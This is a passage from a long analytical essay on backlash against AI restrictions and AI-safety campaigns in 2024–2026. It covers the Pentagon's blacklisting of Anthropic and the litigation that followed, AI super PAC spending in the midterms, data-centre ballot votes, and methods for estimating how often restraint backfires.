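Many users expressed anger at OpenAI. One-star reviews of ChatGPT in Apple's store rose by 775 per cent on the Saturday. A post headed "Cancel and Delete ChatGPT!!!" received 30,000 upvotes on Reddit, and users shared instructions for closing their accounts and moving to Claude. Axios found that some of them also cited a $25 million donation by OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, to a super PAC that supports Trump. A super PAC can spend unlimited sums on elections as long as it doesn't coordinate with the candidates. Sam Altman admitted that the deal "looked opportunistic and sloppy", and OpenAI amended it.

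The evidence of sympathy for Anthropic is thinner. Someone chalked "you give us courage" outside its offices in San Francisco. People who left ChatGPT also seem to have preferred Claude to Google's Gemini, which was fourth in Apple's App Store that weekend. But people angry at OpenAI for taking Anthropic's place would naturally choose Claude, whatever they had thought of Anthropic before. Missy Cummings, a former Navy pilot who studies robotics, gave Anthropic half the blame, saying it had exaggerated what its models could do and so encouraged the military to rely on them.

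Daily download figures can't separate the two motives, since both events happened on the same Friday. Hourly figures might, if they showed a surge between Hegseth's post and OpenAI's announcement. Downloads in June 2026, when the government forced Anthropic to withdraw two of its models, could be another test. OpenAI's deal was months old by then, so a second surge would be better evidence of sympathy for Anthropic. The lack of a surge would be weaker evidence against it, because the withdrawal also left newcomers with fewer models to try.

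Anthropic's support in court is a clearer sign that people objected to the punishment itself. The D.C. Circuit's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026), the ruling in a second lawsuit, lists 15 briefs from outside groups on Anthropic's side and one on the government's. The supporters included 149 former judges, retired military officers, Catholic theologians, civil liberties groups, and employees of OpenAI and Google. Some had their own interests to protect, such as trade associations that feared the government would treat their members the same way.

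The reaction looks much like the outrage that helps other targets, and some of the criticism came from the president's own party. Neil Chilson, a Republican and former chief technologist at the Federal Trade Commission, told reporters that the designation looked like "massive overreach". A company that asks for limits on its own product can evidently attract this kind of support, at least when the punishment is public and the stated reasons for it look weak.

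### What Anthropic lost

Federal agencies started to drop Claude within hours of Trump's post. The Treasury and the State Department stopped using it, and the agency responsible for nuclear weapons issued stop-work orders. Among contractors, Lockheed Martin said it would look to other companies' models, while Microsoft said it could keep working with Anthropic on projects unrelated to defence. One business partner switched to a rival's model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, and more than a hundred corporate customers told Anthropic they had doubts about being associated with it.

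Anthropic, itself a party to the litigation, forecast that the measures would wipe out between half and all of its defence-related revenue and cost it several billion dollars in 2026 if they stayed in full force. They applied in full for only four weeks, because Lin suspended most of them on 26 March. The National Security Agency and NASA reportedly began using Anthropic's new model, Mythos, in April. By September Anthropic was saying the designation had already cost it billions, according to Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

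Government lawyers pointed out that Anthropic's valuation had risen and that it still had its federal contracts. Lin replied that this was because of her own order. A target that persuades a court to suspend its punishment can keep the sympathy while avoiding much of the harm, so Anthropic is a poor guide to what happens to a company without that protection.

The surge in sign-ups could easily have made up for the lost Pentagon contract, but probably not for the losses that Anthropic feared. As a rough estimate, suppose that one new user in 20 subscribes at $20 a month, or $240 a year. The Pentagon agreement was worth at most $100 million a year, and replacing that would take about 417,000 subscribers, or 8.3 million sign-ups. At a million sign-ups a day, Anthropic would need just over a week. Replacing $2 billion would take about 167 million sign-ups, so the surge would have to continue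 at the same rate for more than five months.

### Where the court cases stand

Hegseth had designated Anthropic under two laws, so the company sued in two courts. On 27 August Lin struck down one designation, along with Trump's order and the ban on contractors' dealings with the company. She found that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it in public. She noted that Hegseth had threatened to declare the company essential to national security only days before he called it a risk. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei about the contract to say "we are very close here".

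On 25 September the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the other designation by two votes to one. It applied a 2018 procurement law that covers the risk of someone manipulating a product so that it stops working. The majority held that the person's motives do not matter. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" Anthropic might manipulate its product in this way, as quoted in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). The majority also rejected the retaliation claim, finding that the Pentagon had excluded Anthropic for refusing a contract term, not for its opinions on AI.

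Judge Karen Henderson dissented, arguing that the law was not meant for a contractor that openly enforces limits on the use of its product. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, which was still open in November, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018.

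For now the Pentagon can keep Claude out of its systems, which was the purpose of the designation. It is less clear whether the Pentagon has won the argument over who sets the limits, since Altman said that OpenAI's deal included the same core protections that Anthropic had demanded. But other suppliers may now be more careful. Henderson warned that any company that replaced Anthropic would have to accept the defence secretary's demands or risk the same label. Even a million sign-ups a day would do little to help a contractor that depends on the Pentagon for most of its income.

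### The campaign against Alex Bores

Bores ran in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district, in Manhattan, where Jerry Nadler was retiring. He had sponsored the RAISE Act, one of the first state laws on AI safety. His main opponent in the AI industry, the super PAC Leading the Future, spent about $8 million against him. Its funders include Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

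Leading the Future wants a single, light-touch set of national rules for AI. After the primary, its co-founder Josh Vlasto said it would keep backing candidates who support a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails", according to Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail*. State laws such as the RAISE Act conflict with that aim.

Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who runs a technology trade group, thinks such spending is partly a signal to other politicians. In Rogelberg (2026), *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war*, he describes it as a warning that the industry will target anyone who pushes for AI regulation without its input. Bores took it that way, saying in his concession speech that some of the world's most powerful people had "decided they wanted to make me an example".

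On 23 June Bores lost to Micah Lasher, another state legislator, by about 35 per cent to 39. Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the AI safety group Encode AI, told Axios that Bores had been polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved. Calvin said the backlash against its campaign had brought Bores within a few thousand votes of a seat in Congress.

### Why backlash alone can't explain his rise

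Groups in favour of AI regulation also spent $19 million to support Bores, more than twice what Leading the Future spent against him. About $13 million of that came from Public First, a network partly funded by Anthropic, according to NOTUS's *Jerry Nadler's Handpicked Successor Wins New York Primary*. A little-known candidate with that much support should rise in the polls even if nobody attacks him.

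The timing also suggests that backlash alone does not explain Bores's support. By early March Leading the Future had spent $1.95 million on attacks, while Bores's supporters had spent about $600,000. If the attacks were helping him, his support should have grown then, when they faced the least competition. Transformer's *Both sides claim the lead in AI's high-stakes midterm race* reports three polls from that period. Public First's put him in the lead with 20 per cent, while Leading the Future's and one for George Conway, a rival candidate, both put him at 11 per cent.

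All three sponsors had an interest in the result, though Conway had no obvious reason to favour either AI group. If the two lower polls were right, nearly $2 million of attack advertising had raised Bores's support only to slightly above single digits. Most of his rise came between then and the primary, when his supporters spent roughly another $18 million and his opponents roughly another $6 million.

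Candidates also gain support as undecided voters make up their minds, so Bores's rise needs a comparison. Lasher is a useful one because Leading the Future did not campaign against him.

| Candidate | Public First poll, March | Leading the Future poll, March | Primary result, June | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alex Bores | 20% | 11% | About 35% | 15 to 24 points |
| Micah Lasher | 19% | 6% | 39% | 20 to 33 points |

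Lasher gained more than Bores by either poll, which shows that a candidate in this race could rise by 20 points or more without attacks from the AI industry. But Lasher had advantages of his own, including Nadler's endorsement and $10 million from a super PAC backed by Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor of New York, so we can't infer from his gain exactly how Bores would have done without the attacks.

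Voters' priorities are another reason for doubt. In a Blue Rose Research survey of more than 6,000 people, AI ranked 29th out of 39 issues, although it had risen in importance faster than any other issue. It seems unlikely that many people chose a member of Congress mainly because an AI super PAC had annoyed them.

The attacks may still have helped Bores. They made a state legislator nationally known, much as Streisand's lawsuit drew attention to an obscure photograph. They may also have brought in some of the $19 million, if donors gave because Leading the Future had singled him out. That would be countermobilisation, and a study that subtracted the effect of all the spending on his side would underestimate the backlash. Nobody knows how much Public First would have spent on Bores if Leading the Future had ignored him.

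### Whether the attack worked

Bores lost, so the attack did not backfire in the most obvious sense. But Leading the Future may not have caused his defeat. Prediction markets already had Lasher well ahead in March, and Calvin took the group's failure to celebrate as a sign that it knew it was not responsible.

Leading the Future kept Bores out of Congress, but the district chose another advocate of AI regulation. Lasher had co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supports a moratorium on new data centres. On the night he won, he told the two AI companies that had taken an interest in the seat, "I won't be taking my cues from either of you".

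If the aim was to frighten other politicians, success depends on whether they drop their bills, which one race can't show. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator in Utah, is an early example of one who did not. The White House had pressed him to abandon an AI transparency bill. He made the influence of AI money part of his campaign for the state Senate, won his race the same week, and said he would keep working on AI policy.

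## AI safety campaigns and the opposition they met

Leading the Future spent millions against Bores partly because he had sponsored a law that AI safety advocates wanted. Advocates have also called for a pause in AI development, backed bills in California, protested outside AI companies and publicly resigned from them. Most of these efforts met opposition, but AI companies and their investors had reasons to fight regulation regardless of what advocates did. Opposition counts against a campaign only if it would have been weaker without the campaign.

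### The pause letter

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of powerful technologies, published an open letter asking AI companies to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. GPT-4 was OpenAI's newest model at the time. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, but no major company paused.

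Some people in the safety field fear that such warnings attract builders, because someone who hears that AI could become overwhelmingly powerful may decide to build it first. Some evidence suggests that early warnings had this effect. Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* reports that the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* partly motivated the founding of OpenAI. In February 2023 Altman wrote on Twitter that Eliezer Yudkowsky, perhaps the best-known writer on extinction from AI, had done more than anyone to speed up AGI. He credited Yudkowsky with helping DeepMind get funding and influencing the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been teasing a critic, but as one of OpenAI's founders he was in a position to know what influenced that decision.

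The claim that warnings draw in builders is much weaker for the pause letter. A warning can have this effect only if builders learn something new from it, just as the Streisand effect needs an obscure target. Few investors took AGI seriously in 2014, but when the letter came out in March 2023, ChatGPT had been public for four months and Microsoft had announced a multibillion-dollar investment in OpenAI. Musk, who signed the letter, launched his own AI company, xAI, that July, but he had registered it before the letter was published.

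The letter gave opponents something to attack. In June 2023 the investor Marc Andreessen published an essay that described worry about AI risk as a cult. But online activists who call themselves effective accelerationists had been arguing for faster AI development since 2022, so the letter did not create this opposition. The letter also helped to organise its supporters. PauseAI, founded in May 2023, took its name from the letter, and the Future of Life Institute is now its largest funder, according to Goldman (2026), in *Pause AI and Stop AI*.

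### California's two bills

In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, which applied to AI models that cost more than $100 million to train. OpenAI, Google, Meta, Andreessen Horowitz and several of Wiener's fellow Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments, got some of them, and then said the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. He objected that it singled out models by their size and cost rather than by how people used them, and he asked a group of experts to advise on a better approach.

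Exactly a year later Newsom signed SB 53, a narrower bill by the same senator.

| | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Main duty of developers | Take reasonable care to prevent catastrophes | Publish a safety framework and follow it |
| Ability to shut a model down | Required | Not required |
| Yearly outside audits | Required | Not required |
| Reports of serious safety incidents | Required | Required |
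| Protection for whistleblowers | Yes | Yes |
| Penalties | Up to a tenth of the cost of the computing power used in training, for a first violation | Up to $1 million per violation |
| Result | Vetoed in 2024 | Law since 2025 |

Fierce opposition killed SB 1047, but it is less clear whether the bill backfired. A modest transparency bill might have passed in 2024, in which case the fight over SB 1047 delayed such a law by a year. But SB 53 drew on a report by experts Newsom appointed after vetoing SB 1047, so it might not exist without the earlier bill. The defeat also did no lasting damage to Wiener, who won a seat in Congress in November 2026 with support from Public First.

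The opponents of SB 1047 would probably have fought any bill that made them liable for catastrophes, and they opposed SB 53 less strongly. This suggests they were reacting more to what SB 1047 required than to the safety movement behind it.

### The industry's super PACs

In 2025, after SB 1047, the industry's allies in Congress proposed a moratorium on state AI laws, but the Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to drop it. Leading the Future launched the next month. Transformer reports that it started with more than $100 million and a promise to oppose candidates who did not support its agenda.

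The timing suggests that state legislation helped provoke the super PAC, but the industry also had a model to copy. *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) describes how Fairshake, the cryptocurrency industry's main super PAC, took credit for unseating the Ohio senator Sherrod Brown in 2024. Andreessen Horowitz was a major funder of both super PACs. Crypto companies organized politically without facing a movement that warned of existential risk, so AI companies would probably have organized too once lawmakers began to regulate them. The safety campaigns may have led AI companies to organize sooner and influenced whom their super PAC attacked.

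The industry's spending then met organised opposition. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's nonprofit arm, according to *The AI factions* (Gage, 2026). Two newer groups, Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, set out to defeat candidates friendly to the industry. By 6 November 2026, AI-focused super PACs had spent $72.3 million, of which $27.9 million came from the industry's side and $44.4 million from groups that wanted more regulation. Another tracker, run by White, puts the total at $79 million, according to *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026).

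Some of the pro-regulation money was a response to Leading the Future. The two sides disagree about what the industry gained by spending first. In an article republished by Encode AI, Brad Carson, who co-leads Public First, called Bores's loss "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory" because it showed how much safety donors could raise. Carson's side had just spent millions on the losing campaign, which gave him a reason to describe the result favorably.

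### The attack on Altman's home

On 10 April 2026 a 20-year-old man threw a firebomb at Altman's house in San Francisco and then tried to set fire to OpenAI's headquarters, according to federal charges described in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash*. Nobody was hurt. Prosecutors say he was carrying a document that described a plan to kill Altman and referred to humanity's "impending extinction" by AI.

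Two days later Sriram Krishnan, a White House adviser on AI, wrote that "the doomers need to take a serious look at what they have helped incite". "Doomer" is a mocking name for people who warn that AI could cause a catastrophe. Others replied that AI executives, including Altman, had given similar warnings.

Goldman reports that the suspect had posted 34 messages on PauseAI's public chat server over two years, none explicitly calling for violence. Stop AI, a smaller group that favours civil disobedience, says he asked on its forum whether talking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting when someone told him it would. Both groups condemned the attack and said he had never been a member.

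Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has long criticised these groups, argues that telling anxious young people that extinction is imminent can radicalise them even if nobody mentions violence. Transformer points out that decades of grave warnings about climate change have not led to similar attacks on oil executives, and suggests that political organising may give angry people something better to do. One attack cannot settle either argument. The climate comparison is imperfect because most climate activists do not believe that a few named executives could kill everyone within years.

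It is unknown whether the attack reduced public support for regulating AI. Transformer quotes Instagram users who cheered the attacker on and asked how to pay his bail, while people who worked on AI safety condemned him. These comments show only what some people were willing to post, but they do not suggest that the public turned against the cause in disgust. The attack's clearer effect was to give the movement's opponents an accusation they could use again.

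### The September campaign

Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had helped train models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was correct and that the company had no plan yet. Coxon's post had 173 million views by late September. According to The News International's *Anthropic insider’s viral resignation reaches congress* (2026), the post got three senators from opposite ends of the AI debate to back the same bill.

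Trump and his allies responded within a week. Trump called fears of AI taking over the world "a HOAX", and *I am the Hoax Buster* (Basu, 2026) describes how he made the dispute personal. Senior officials also attacked effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and that supplied much of the early money and talent for AI safety (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). By 24 September, Trump's allies were trying to make Dario Amodei the face of AI "doomerism" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO*).

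In *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?* (2026), published by the newsletter Model Republic, Tyler Johnston tried to find out who was driving the campaign on Twitter. Johnston used keyword searches and AI tools to collect more than 10,000 tweets, identified dozens of accounts pushing the attacks, and sorted their posts into nine themes. One called effective altruism a doomer cult, another tied AI safety to the "woke left", and a third attacked METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. All nine spiked just after Coxon resigned.

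Many of the most active accounts belonged to people or groups linked to the White House or the AI industry, including Leading the Future and Andreessen Horowitz. But some frequent posters had no known industry ties, and a few were left-wing critics who dismiss safety fears as industry hype.

Johnston has a stake in the answer because the campaign was aimed at people like him. He founded the Midas Project, a watchdog group that campaigns against AI companies' safety failings and that OpenAI subpoenaed in 2025. He began his research by looking for accounts that promoted the attacks, so his data can show that industry figures took part but not what share of the criticism came from them. The simultaneous spike doesn't prove coordination either, because everyone was reacting to the same news. Amodei had also just published an essay calling for companies to pace frontier development, and Johnston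 thinks this essay prompted the attacks on METR.

Critics make the same accusation against safety campaigners. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* (2026), Ben Goertzel, who runs an AGI project, argues that Coxon belonged to an organised network of people worried about AI before he joined either company, and that the network helped him publicise his resignation. Goertzel accepts that Coxon's fears seem sincere, and Johnston accepts that well-funded groups are working to spread warnings about AI. Both sides were probably organised, but that does not make either side's arguments wrong.

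The opposition predated the resignation. Johnston says that versions of these arguments had circulated for a long time, and several of the groups repeating them already existed to fight regulation. This resembles the elite-led mobilisation seen in Iowa. The resignation probably increased the president's involvement, since Trump and his officials attacked the safety movement far more directly afterwards.

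The same week also brought the movement a lot of attention. Johnston cites Blue Rose Research polling that suggests AI's importance to the public rose more in one week than in the previous year. Critics quoted in *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) called the administration's attacks a distraction from that growing concern. The resignation seems to have helped the movement with voters and hurt it with the White House, and it is hard to say which matters more.

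### The midterm elections

By the midterm elections on 3 November 2026, the AI industry's super PACs had become cautious. Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*, reported that they were changing tactics in the face of a bipartisan backlash. Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

Leading the Future's record depends on which races one counts. CNBC reported before the election that 25 of the 28 candidates it had backed had won their primaries, and only one had lost. White shows that such figures can mean little, because giving money to likely winners raises the average. Fairshake won all 74 races in which its candidate was the favourite but only 10 of the 18 competitive ones. In the general election, Leading the Future entered three competitive races and lost them all. Its largest expenditure was $4.8 million in support of Darline Graham, a Republican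 senator in South Carolina, who lost to an opponent who called her "Data Center Darline".

Republicans backed by the pro-regulation side also did badly, so the results do not clearly show that voters punished candidates for taking AI money. Gage names 13 candidates whom the two main networks backed in the general election, excluding Leading the Future's candidates in safe seats.

| Network | Democrats who won | Republicans who won |
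|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future | 1 of 1 | 0 of 3 |
| Public First | 4 of 4 | 1 of 5 |

Party alone predicts 12 of the 13 results. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats that night, and a Republican was likely to lose a close race whichever AI network paid for the advertisements. Party could also explain the record of Guardrails Alliance and Tomorrow Together, whose 11 targets all lost. Both groups targeted Jon Husted of Ohio, so they opposed only ten different candidates, nine of them Republicans.

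Newsweek's *Data Centers Were the Big Loser of the Midterms* (2026) found that 13 of the 15 House Republicans who had lost by the day after the election had records that favoured rapid AI development. That would be evidence of a backlash only if such records were less common among the Republicans who kept their seats.

The local votes on data centres, the buildings full of computers that AI runs on, are much better evidence of what the public wants. Voters sided against the industry in 40 of 41 ballot measures, by an average margin of 49 points according to Fortune, or roughly three votes to one. Mills (2026) reports in *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown* that they approved 27 measures that restricted or opposed data centres and rejected 13 that would have helped to build them. Nathaniel Persily, a law professor at Stanford, saw little difference between Democratic and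 Republican areas.

Places that vote on data centres are likely to be ones where people already object to them, but national polls also show opposition. In a Gallup survey in May, seven in ten Americans opposed an AI data centre in their own community, and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) found that most Republican voters did too.

The polls seem to conflict on whether any of this affected people's choice of candidate. In NBC's exit poll, 56 per cent of voters called AI and data centres a crucial or major factor in their vote. Brent Buchanan, a Republican pollster, found that only 1 per cent said AI drove their vote. The gap probably comes from the questions. A voter can call six issues major, but if she has to name the one that mattered most, she will choose the cost of living over AI. The CBS poll supports Buchanan's reading, because Republicans who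 opposed data centres still mostly voted for Republicans.

### Experts or a mass movement

Anton Leicht, a writer on AI policy, warned in September 2025 that trying to build a popular movement for AI safety would do more harm than good. He gives several reasons in *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*.

A movement needs a simple demand that lasts for years, but useful AI safety policy changes as the technology does. One critic thinks a movement built around a pause at GPT-4's level would now be stuck with an unworkable demand. An AI safety movement also can't measure its progress as road safety campaigners do, by checking whether fewer people are dying, because nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. And because arguments about extinction move few people, the movement would have to recruit people who are angry about jobs or the environment, who could then take it over.

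Leicht also thinks a movement would damage what safety advocates already have. In his view, senators voted 99 to 1 against the moratorium because they believed the opposition to it was genuine. If advocates had visibly spent money to create that opposition, the industry could have dismissed it as fake. Experts would lose credibility too, because the public would blame them for the movement's worst behaviour. He doubts that people could tell the experts from a radical flank when the same donors fund both. He would prefer separate groups with narrow causes, such as Encode's work on child safety.

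In Transformer, Alex McCoy, an organiser at the advocacy group Humans First, makes the opposing case that Congress will act on AI one way or another and that whichever groups turn up will shape the law. The expert route also has a weak record. Trump cancelled one of its main achievements, President Biden's 2023 order on AI.

In *AI safety has been getting polarization wrong* (2026), the journalist Garrison Lovely argues that advocates should welcome partisan support. He is more worried that the movement is too timid than that it will damage its reputation. He thinks a politician who adopts a popular issue looks better, while the issue looks no worse. For example, he says that when Bernie Sanders opposed Flock cameras, which record passing cars, many right-wing users said they disliked Sanders but agreed with him. Lovely also points out that Trump retreated on tariffs under intense partisan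 criticism. He favours funding groups on both the left and the right.

Events since Leicht wrote have partly supported his argument. In September 2026, opponents accused the safety movement of running a paid influence campaign, much as he had feared. But their targets included METR and effective altruist donors, who represent the expert side of the field, so avoiding mass politics did not protect that side. The data centre votes also support his point about capture. Voters complained about electricity bills and water, and a local data centre ban does not make AI models safer. In a 2025 poll cited by Transformer, extinction ranked last among the public's worries about AI.

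The same votes support Lovely on one point, since Republican areas restricted data centres even though the issue had prominent champions on the left. Politicians are more divided than voters. Newsweek scored members of Congress from 1 (AI sceptic) to 5 (AI booster). Republicans averaged 3.64 on data centres and Democrats 1.97, but the parties were close on the other four subjects, including safety. Lovely's argument would be much weaker if that gap spread to safety and voters began to follow their politicians. According to Transformer, Felix de Simone of PauseAI US fears this outcome because it happened with climate change.

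The CBS poll also weakens Lovely's argument. Partisan criticism puts pressure on a president if it can cost his party votes, but Republicans who disliked data centres mostly stayed loyal. Lovely's tariff example has another explanation. When Trump suspended most of his new tariffs in April 2025, stocks and government bonds had just fallen sharply, so investors wanted him to retreat as much as his critics did. Investors would probably oppose a pause in AI development, and Lovely expects it to be exceedingly difficult to get Trump to do anything he thinks would hurt the stock market.

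## Forecasting a reaction before acting

Leicht and Lovely disagree about how people would react to a mass movement for AI safety, and both support their forecasts with examples. Examples are a poor guide to how often restraint backfires, because people are much more likely to cite a backfire than a quiet success.

### Correcting for what becomes known

Suppose governments, companies and campaigners carry out 100 interventions, and 10 of them backfire. Backfires make good stories, so 9 of the 10 become known. Restraint that works rarely makes the news, so only 9 of the other 90 become known. Anyone who studies the 18 known cases will think half of all interventions backfire, when the true rate is one in ten.

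The correction is:

true odds = odds among known cases × (chance a success becomes known ÷ chance a backfire becomes known)

In the example, this gives 1 × (0.1 ÷ 0.9), or odds of 1 to 9. If half the known cases are backfires, the true rate is 25 per cent if backfires are three times as likely as other cases to become known, and 5 per cent if they are 19 times as likely. Nobody has measured this ratio, so famous cases can show how backfires happen but cannot be used to estimate how common they are.

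A better base rate comes from a list of interventions compiled without looking at their results. The studies of American book bans and of banned influencers both started from such lists, and the typical restraint did not backfire in either.

The political scientist Eric Patashnik catalogued episodes of policy backlash reported in *The New York Times* from 1960 to 2019. According to SoRelle's (2025) review of his book *Countermobilization*, such episodes have become more common since the 1970s. The catalogue can't give a base rate for backlash because it doesn't count the reforms that passed without backlash.

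The reference class, meaning the group of past cases used for comparison, also has to resemble the planned act. *Forecasting Replication Study Results from Meta-Analyses* (2026) deals with both problems in infant psychology. It uses published studies to forecast what new laboratories will find when they repeat an experiment, reweighting the published results to correct for publication bias and adjusting each one to the conditions of the new study.

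Nobody has enough data on backlash for formal reference class forecasting, but a forecaster can do it roughly. A government that wants to block a chatbot could compare the block with China's block on Instagram, which halved use, and with book bans, which sometimes increased borrowing. The Instagram case is closer because the chatbot block would cover everyone who hears about it. If several reference classes seem equally close, the forecaster should report the range of outcomes across them.

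### The break-even point

An intervention can be worth carrying out even if it might backfire. The calculation is:

expected net effect = direct gain − (chance of a reaction × cost of the reaction)

Suppose an intervention's direct gain is 10 and a reaction would cause a loss of 25, in the same units. The intervention is worthwhile on average if the chance of a reaction is below 40 per cent (10 divided by 25). At the true rate of 10 per cent in the earlier example, the expected net gain is 7.5. At the 50 per cent suggested by the known cases, the expected net loss is 2.5. A planner who calculated correctly but used the 50 per cent rate would drop a useful measure because of selection bias.

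| Direct gain | Cost of a reaction | Worthwhile if the chance of a reaction is |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 25 | Below 40% |
| 5 | 25 | Below 20% |
| 10 | 50 | Below 20% |
| 10 | 12 | Below 83% |
| 10 | 8 | Anything, even 100% |

In the last row, a reaction is certain to leave the restrainer ahead, so there can be a backlash but no backfire.

The formula assumes that the restrainer keeps the direct gain even if people react. OpenAI's directors lost that gain when the reaction put Altman back in charge. If a reaction would undo the intervention, the restrainer gains 10 only when nobody reacts, and the break-even chance of a reaction falls to 10 ÷ 35, or about 29 per cent.

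### Whether the estimates are too arbitrary

Anthony DiGiovanni's doubt about weighing upsides against downsides applies here. Nobody can say why the harm from a reaction should be set at 25 rather than 50, yet the choice changes the break-even point by a factor of two, so a planner who already wants to act can pick numbers that favor acting.

A rough range is sometimes enough. If the gain is between 8 and 12 and the cost of a reaction is between 20 and 30, the break-even chance of a reaction is between 27 and 60 per cent. If a planner thinks the chance is between 5 and 20 per cent, acting is worthwhile whichever of these figures are right. If the planner's range is 20 to 50 per cent, the calculation doesn't settle whether to act.

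Another reply is that people who hold back for fear of backlash also rely on an estimate, usually without stating it. This shows that nobody can avoid guessing, but it doesn't make the guesses more accurate.

There is evidence that forecasts of this general kind can be accurate. Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave AI models the published plans of economic studies and asked them to predict the results. The models had no web access, and their training ended before the results came out. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers. The newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered 862 of them with a typical error of 0.053 standard deviations, compared with 0.082 for guessing the average effect in the other papers.

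The models also gave a range meant to contain the result 80 per cent of the time. For five of the six models, the range contained it between 75 and 83 per cent of the time. Results were harder to predict when the range was wide, so its width gave some indication of how reliable a prediction was.

This is weak evidence about backlash because few of the interventions had harmful effects, though the sample included two studies of restrictions, on phones in schools and on buying sugary drinks with food benefits. The forecasts also concern outcomes that researchers could measure soon afterwards. DiGiovanni's objection remains strong for the long-term effects that matter most to AI safety advocates, such as whether a campaign makes a catastrophe less likely decades later.

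### How well people predict reactions

Campaigners seem to be poor judges of their own tactics. Before their experiments on the activist's dilemma, Willer and his colleagues surveyed 121 activists. All but seven were at least somewhat willing to use extreme tactics, according to Stanford Graduate School of Business, and the activists expected those tactics to increase popular support. *Extreme Protest Tactics Reduce Popular Support for Social Movements*, an earlier version of the research, found that such tactics reduced support in experiments on animal rights, Black Lives Matter and anti-Trump protests.

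The activists may have been less wrong than this suggests. They may have expected to win more supporters in total because more people would hear of them, and Ozden points out that the experiments didn't measure this effect.

Scholars of protest rate disruption as more effective than the experiments suggest. In Apollo Academic Surveys' *Social Change and Protests* (2023), a survey of 120 academics, 69 per cent thought disruptive tactics effective for a cause with high public awareness and support, such as climate change. Only 30 per cent thought so for a well-known but unpopular cause, such as opposition to vaccines. By this reasoning, disruption is more likely to help opponents of data centres, whom most of the public supports, than people whose main worry is extinction.

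Apollo Academic Surveys' *Expert survey on social movements and protest* (2023) defined "effective" as bringing about overall positive outcomes, so a scholar could call a protest effective even if it reduced public support for the movement. Many of the scholars said that their answers depended on the circumstances. The sociologist Pamela Oliver wrote that "the problem is that context always matters". Nobody has scored these opinions against later events.

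Researchers have tested the accuracy of forecasts in other areas. In *Forecasting Social Science*, DellaVigna and Vivalt (2025) analysed 53,298 forecasts of the results of 100 research projects, 66 of which had reported results. The forecasters expected larger effects than the studies found, but their average forecast was a good guide to which effects would be larger. Academics were slightly more accurate than others, though expertise in the field made no difference. More confident forecasters were less accurate.

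Other studies agree that forecasters exaggerate, but disagree about the value of expertise:

- *Politicizing mask-wearing* asked 1,034 people how well seven messages would encourage Republicans and Democrats to wear masks. Academics and professionals in behavioural science did better than laypeople, but every group overestimated the effects.
- Broockman, Kalla and colleagues (2024), in *Political practitioners poorly predict which messages persuade the public*, tested people who work for campaigns, polling firms and advocacy groups. The Democratic Strategist's *Predicting Success of Political Messages Is a Challenge* reports that 1,524 of them made 22,763 predictions and did barely better than chance. They were no better than laypeople at judging 172 messages on 21 issues, according to Yale University's *Political pros no better than public in predicting which messages persuade* (2024).
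- UCLA Anderson Review describes two year-long tournaments on social change in which social scientists were no more accurate than the general public.

These results favour averaging several people's independent guesses over relying on one confident adviser. They also suggest that estimates of how strongly people will react are probably too high, although most of the studies tested efforts to help or persuade people rather than restrain them.

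OpenAI's directors made the opposite mistake. Sutskever later testified that he had not expected employees to feel strongly either way about Altman's dismissal. Three days after the dismissal, Fortune (2023) reported that more than 500 of the company's 700 employees had signed the letter threatening to leave. Research on average forecasts can't help much with a mistake like this, because nobody seems to have asked how employees would react.

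### Early forecasts of a backlash against AI

In an early Twitter poll, 1,106 people estimated the chance of a strong, organised backlash against AI within 20 years. About 69 per cent of them put it above 20 per cent. The voters were a self-selected 1 per cent of one account's followers, so the poll is weak evidence of what people in general expected. Their forecasts also can't be scored properly, because "above 20 per cent" includes both people who thought a backlash was unlikely and people who were nearly certain of it.

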